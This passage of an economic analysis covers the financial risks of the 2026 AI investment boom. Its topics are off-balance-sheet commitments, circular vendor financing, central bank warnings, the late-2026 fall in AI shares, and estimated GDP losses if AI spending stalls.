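|---|---|---|---|
| FactSet, July 2026 | Five hyperscalers | about $820 billion | Lease commitments not yet on the balance sheet |
| Federal Reserve, November 2026 | Seven technology companies | more than $3 trillion | Leases not yet started, contracts to pay whether or not the company uses what it ordered, and guarantees of what assets will be worth |
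| ECB, November 2026 | Eight companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic | more than $4 trillion | All commitments off the balance sheet |
| Bank of England, November 2026 | Hyperscalers | slightly more than $4 trillion | Debt already issued, leases, purchases, guarantees and backup loans |

The Federal Reserve and ECB figures come from Lichtenberg, and the details of the Bank of England's figures come from EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The largest totals are several times the five hyperscalers' debt of about $700 billion, but they cover many years of payments for chips, electricity and buildings that the companies may well need, and are not forecasts of losses. The ECB's total may also count the same computing twice, once when Anthropic promises to rent it from a cloud company and again when that company promises to buy the chips.

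These contracts would make it harder to stop spending quickly, because a company can drop a plan to build in 2028 at little cost but can't cancel a signed order so easily. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* warns that shortages of chips and power encourage companies to sign longer contracts, which leave them more exposed if demand is weaker than expected. Many data-centre leases do let the tenant leave early. If a hyperscaler left early, the building's owner and the owner's lenders would bear more of the loss.

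Some of those lenders are private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying tradable bonds. The BIS reports that direct lending funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of all their loans. Some funds open to ordinary investors have already had to sell assets because so many people wanted their money back. Banks also lend to private credit funds, so losses could reach the banks indirectly.

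Slok (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that this boom has more stable funding than earlier ones. Pension funds and insurers supply much of the money and can wait many years for repayment, whereas bank depositors can withdraw theirs overnight. That makes a sudden panic less likely, but it wouldn't prevent losses if borrowers failed. Slok gives the example of a data centre with a 20-year life, but that lifespan fits the building better than the equipment inside it. FactSet estimates that about 60% of capex in 2026 goes on processors and servers, which companies write off over five or six years.

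### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Chipmakers and cloud companies also finance the firms that buy from them. The BIS calls this circular financing. A supplier buys a stake in an AI developer or a smaller cloud company, which commits itself to buying chips or computing from the supplier. Nvidia, for example, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave. A simple invented deal shows what this does to a supplier's accounts:

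1. A chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer.
2. The developer spends the $10 billion on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make.
3. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit. It has $4 billion less cash than before and owns shares that it values at $10 billion.
4. If the developer fails, the chipmaker writes off the $10 billion. That cancels the $6 billion profit and leaves a loss of $4 billion, which is what the chips cost to make.

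A chipmaker that finances an AI developer's chip purchases is acting much like a carmaker that lends a customer the money to buy a car. The deal is ordinary vendor finance if the developer has enough paying customers to need the chips and could have raised the money elsewhere on similar terms. In that case, the chipmaker would have sold about as many chips without the deal.

The deal inflates demand if the developer would have bought fewer chips without the supplier's money. It can also inflate the price of the chips. If the chipmaker paid $10 billion for shares that independent investors would have bought for only $7 billion, it has in effect given a $3 billion discount on its chips, and $7 billion is a better measure of its revenue.

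Anthropic's purchases look more like ordinary vendor finance than OpenAI's do, because Anthropic's revenue more than covers its computing bill, while OpenAI needs investors' money to pay much of its own. The ECB is right that circular deals make it hard to tell how much demand there would be without them, but some of the demand is real.

Circular deals also affect profits because Amazon and Alphabet record gains on their stakes in Anthropic as "other income" when its value rises, as Lichtenberg notes. Those gains don't measure how well the companies' data centres are doing, and now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the companies could record losses instead if the share price falls over a quarter.

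Nvidia has backed some customers' data-centre loans as well as buying their shares. Croucher reports that it now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about such support. If it cuts back, orders that continue without its help will be better evidence of demand than those it helped pay for.

### What central banks and the IMF say

Official warnings grew stronger during 2026. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues judged that the AI boom posed moderate risks to the economy and the financial system. In April, the International Monetary Fund warned that AI investment could slow significantly if the conflict in the Middle East continued, and that a slowdown would hurt firms that depend on circular financing. But it judged that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently".

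By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was describing AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that trouble in one market had become more likely to spread to others. The Bank also thinks AI companies' demand for funding may be helping to raise interest rates around the world.

None of these institutions predicts a banking crisis. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that a fall in AI asset prices would not do serious direct damage to euro-area banks, though it could affect them through their links to investment funds. The largest technology companies are unlikely to default. Smaller borrowers, such as specialist cloud companies and data-centre contractors, are more at risk, and the BIS describes them as financially weaker.

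Some of those borrowers already face very high borrowing costs. In late November 2026, CoreWeave's bonds yielded almost 18%, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. A company that builds a $10 billion data centre lasting five years must earn $2.6 billion a year after running costs to repay its investors with a 10% return. At 18%, it must earn $3.2 billion, about a fifth more. The higher rate may therefore make a data centre not worth building, even if demand for computing is unchanged.

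### The fall in AI shares from October to December 2026

Investors had worried about AI spending well before the autumn. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) mentions selling early in the year because of companies' growing debts and doubts about returns. Veiga's *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026) reports that shares in Amazon and Alphabet each fell about 5% in a day in June over similar doubts.

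The later fall was much larger. In October, chipmakers' shares were dropping even as the companies reported record profits (CNA, *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?*, 2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the fall to the midterm elections, in which voters backed limits on data centres.

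The Nasdaq then lost 10% in the week to 20 November, its worst week since 2020. A 5.28% drop on the Friday erased its gains for the year, according to AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Faridi (2026) reports in *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* that by 1 December the broader S&P 500 had also lost its gains for the year and was in a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10% from its peak. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on 4 December, according to the news agency Xinhua, still about an eighth below its October record.

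Investors gave many reasons for the November fall. Croucher emphasises borrowing costs, because the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds was near 5% and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. Anthropic's flotation also tested how much investors would pay for AI companies. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week to 20 November after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, then rose sharply when the board reinstated him the following Monday. The Bank of England says hedge funds amplified some market moves by reducing their borrowing. The technology analyst Dan Ives called the selling "panic driven" and advised investors not to join in.

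### What a fall in prices proves

A fall in share prices doesn't prove that there was a bubble, because it can happen when nobody expects lower profits. In a simple textbook model:

share price = next year's payment to shareholders / (required return − growth rate)

If a company will pay $3 per share next year, payments will grow by 5% a year, and investors require an 8% return, each share is worth $3 / (0.08 − 0.05), or $100. If higher interest rates lead investors to require 8.5%, the price falls to about $86. The price falls by the same amount if the required return stays at 8% but investors expect growth of only 4.5%.

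Only the second fall reflects lower hopes for the business. Both falls are 14%, slightly more than the Nasdaq lost between October and 4 December, so the size of that loss is not enough to tell which happened. In practice, investors probably changed their minds about both.

Share prices also move a lot for reasons that have little to do with long-term profits. On 25 November Anthropic's shares briefly traded 11% below their offer price, CFi.CN reported. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Forlini. The price had risen more than 60% in nine days, and few kinds of news could raise expectations of a company's future profits by that much so quickly.

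A recovery wouldn't prove that prices had been reasonable, either. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier, but that revenue is other companies' AI spending. It shows that those companies are still building, but doesn't show whether they will earn their money back.

Aldasoro and colleagues point out that share prices had risen much further than the prices of AI companies' debt would suggest. Shareholders and lenders can disagree for good reason, so this gap isn't necessarily a warning. If a company has a small chance of enormous profits and a large chance of failure, its shares may be valuable while its bonds are risky, because lenders receive only the agreed interest even if it succeeds.

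Defaults, lower profit forecasts and falling rental prices for computing power would be better evidence of a bubble or overinvestment than share prices. The evidence from profits is reassuring so far, because the ECB finds that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations, according to Croucher.

### The direct loss if AI investment stops growing or falls

Economic growth can slow even if AI investment doesn't fall. If companies spend the same amount next year as this year, after adjusting for prices, AI investment contributes nothing to growth. Technology investment contributed about one percentage point to annualised growth of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but AI-related imports offset nearly all of that. If the investment had stopped growing, imports would have changed too. If both had stopped growing, GDP growth would still have been close to 4.3%, rather than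 the 3.3% or so that results from subtracting the investment alone.

An actual fall in investment would do more damage. The direct loss, as a percentage of GDP, is the category's share of GDP multiplied by the percentage fall. The table uses shares of roughly 5% for information processing equipment and software and 1.8%, Goldman Sachs's figure, for AI investment.

| What happens | Loss before imports | Loss if half the spending is on imports |
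|---|---|---|
| Technology investment falls by a fifth | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| AI investment falls by a fifth | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| AI investment falls by half | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| AI investment stops completely | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Half is only a rough guess at the share of the spending that goes to imports. Most servers come from abroad, but Americans construct the buildings and write most of the software. A halt to construction would therefore eliminate more American jobs per dollar of lost spending than a halt to server purchases.

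Growth would slow by more than the table suggests, because the boom's current contribution to growth would also end. If technology investment adds one percentage point to growth one year and subtracts one the next, growth falls by two points before allowing for imports.

Other investment could make up part of the loss as homebuilders and manufacturers found it easier to borrow and hire. Furman's rough guess is that it would make up about half. That would take time, and it wouldn't happen if lenders had lost so much money on data centres that they cut back on all their lending.

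### Adding the loss from household spending

A crash in share prices would also reduce consumer spending. A lasting loss of $10 trillion would erase less than a third of the increase in American households' financial assets since late 2022. If households cut their annual spending by 1.5 cents for each dollar lost, as Knightley assumes, consumer spending would fall by $150 billion a year. At McKay's three cents, it would fall by $300 billion. These declines equal between 0.5% and 0.9% of GDP, or somewhat less after subtracting imported goods.

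If AI investment also fell by half, and half of it was spent on imports, the combined loss would be between 0.9% and 1.4% of GDP. If the rest of the economy was adding two percentage points to growth, GDP would still grow by between 0.6% and 1.1% over the year. A recession would require further losses, for example from people who lost their jobs spending much less or from banks cutting back their lending.

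The two losses would probably not happen at the same time. Share prices can fall in a week, but people usually adjust their spending over months or years, and signed contracts would keep some construction going for a while.

Consumer spending is much larger than AI investment. If households spent 1% less, total spending would fall by $223 billion, as much as if American AI investment fell by 38%.

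### Comparisons with 2001 and other scenarios

The technology bust after 2000 is the closest American precedent. GDP growth fell from 4.1% in 2000 to 1.0% in 2001, and the recession was mild even though the Nasdaq eventually lost more than three-quarters of its value. A similar crash might now have a larger effect on consumer spending, because shares make up a bigger part of American households' wealth than they did in the late 1990s, according to the BIS.

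The BIS also notes that the canal, railway, 1920s and dot-com booms all ended in recessions. Those are four of the most famous booms, so they may overstate how often booms end that way. Australia's mining boom and the American shale boom, which Aldasoro and colleagues include in their comparison, ended without a recession.

The BIS has also modelled the kind of race Ahamed describes, in which companies overspend because each hopes to win the market. In the model, the industry as a whole can lose money if AI turns out to be only half as productive as expected and investors withdraw part of their money. The model covers losses for AI companies, not the effect on GDP.

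The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, is more worried about American growth. EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI capex and the extra consumer spending from higher share prices together add more than one percentage point to growth. EPI thinks the stock market is already in a bubble, and that a crash would also bring down much of the capex, since companies are building in the hope of future profits. This is plausible but would not necessarily happen, because companies with large operating cash flows can keep building after their share prices fall, and may have to if they have signed contracts.

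If a slowdown in AI spending caused a recession, EPI would want the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates and Congress to send money to struggling families, as they usually do in recessions. This could replace much of the lost demand, since the workers and factories would still be there. It wouldn't repay the people who had financed unprofitable data centres.

The Federal Reserve had more freedom to cut interest rates in 2001, when it lowered its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. In late 2026 it was still raising rates, and inflation was high. A halt in AI investment would reduce demand for chips, electricity and construction workers, which should help bring inflation down. But it would do little to lower oil prices, and the Federal Reserve might hesitate to cut rates while fuel prices were pushing up inflation.

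Government help could be harder to pay for as well. The Bank of England warns that rising public debts have left governments around the world less able to respond to shocks. The United States could still borrow to support households, but at interest rates near 5%, each additional $500 billion of debt would cost about $25 billion a year in interest.

Some forecasters expect a slowdown in 2027 without a crash. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, thinks a slowdown in AI investment is likely and that many consumers have little room left to absorb higher prices, according to the Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026). Goldman Sachs, by contrast, expects American AI investment to keep growing faster than the economy. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners would welcome slower spending, Croucher reports,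 because it would leave the hyperscalers with more cash and could make the boom last longer.
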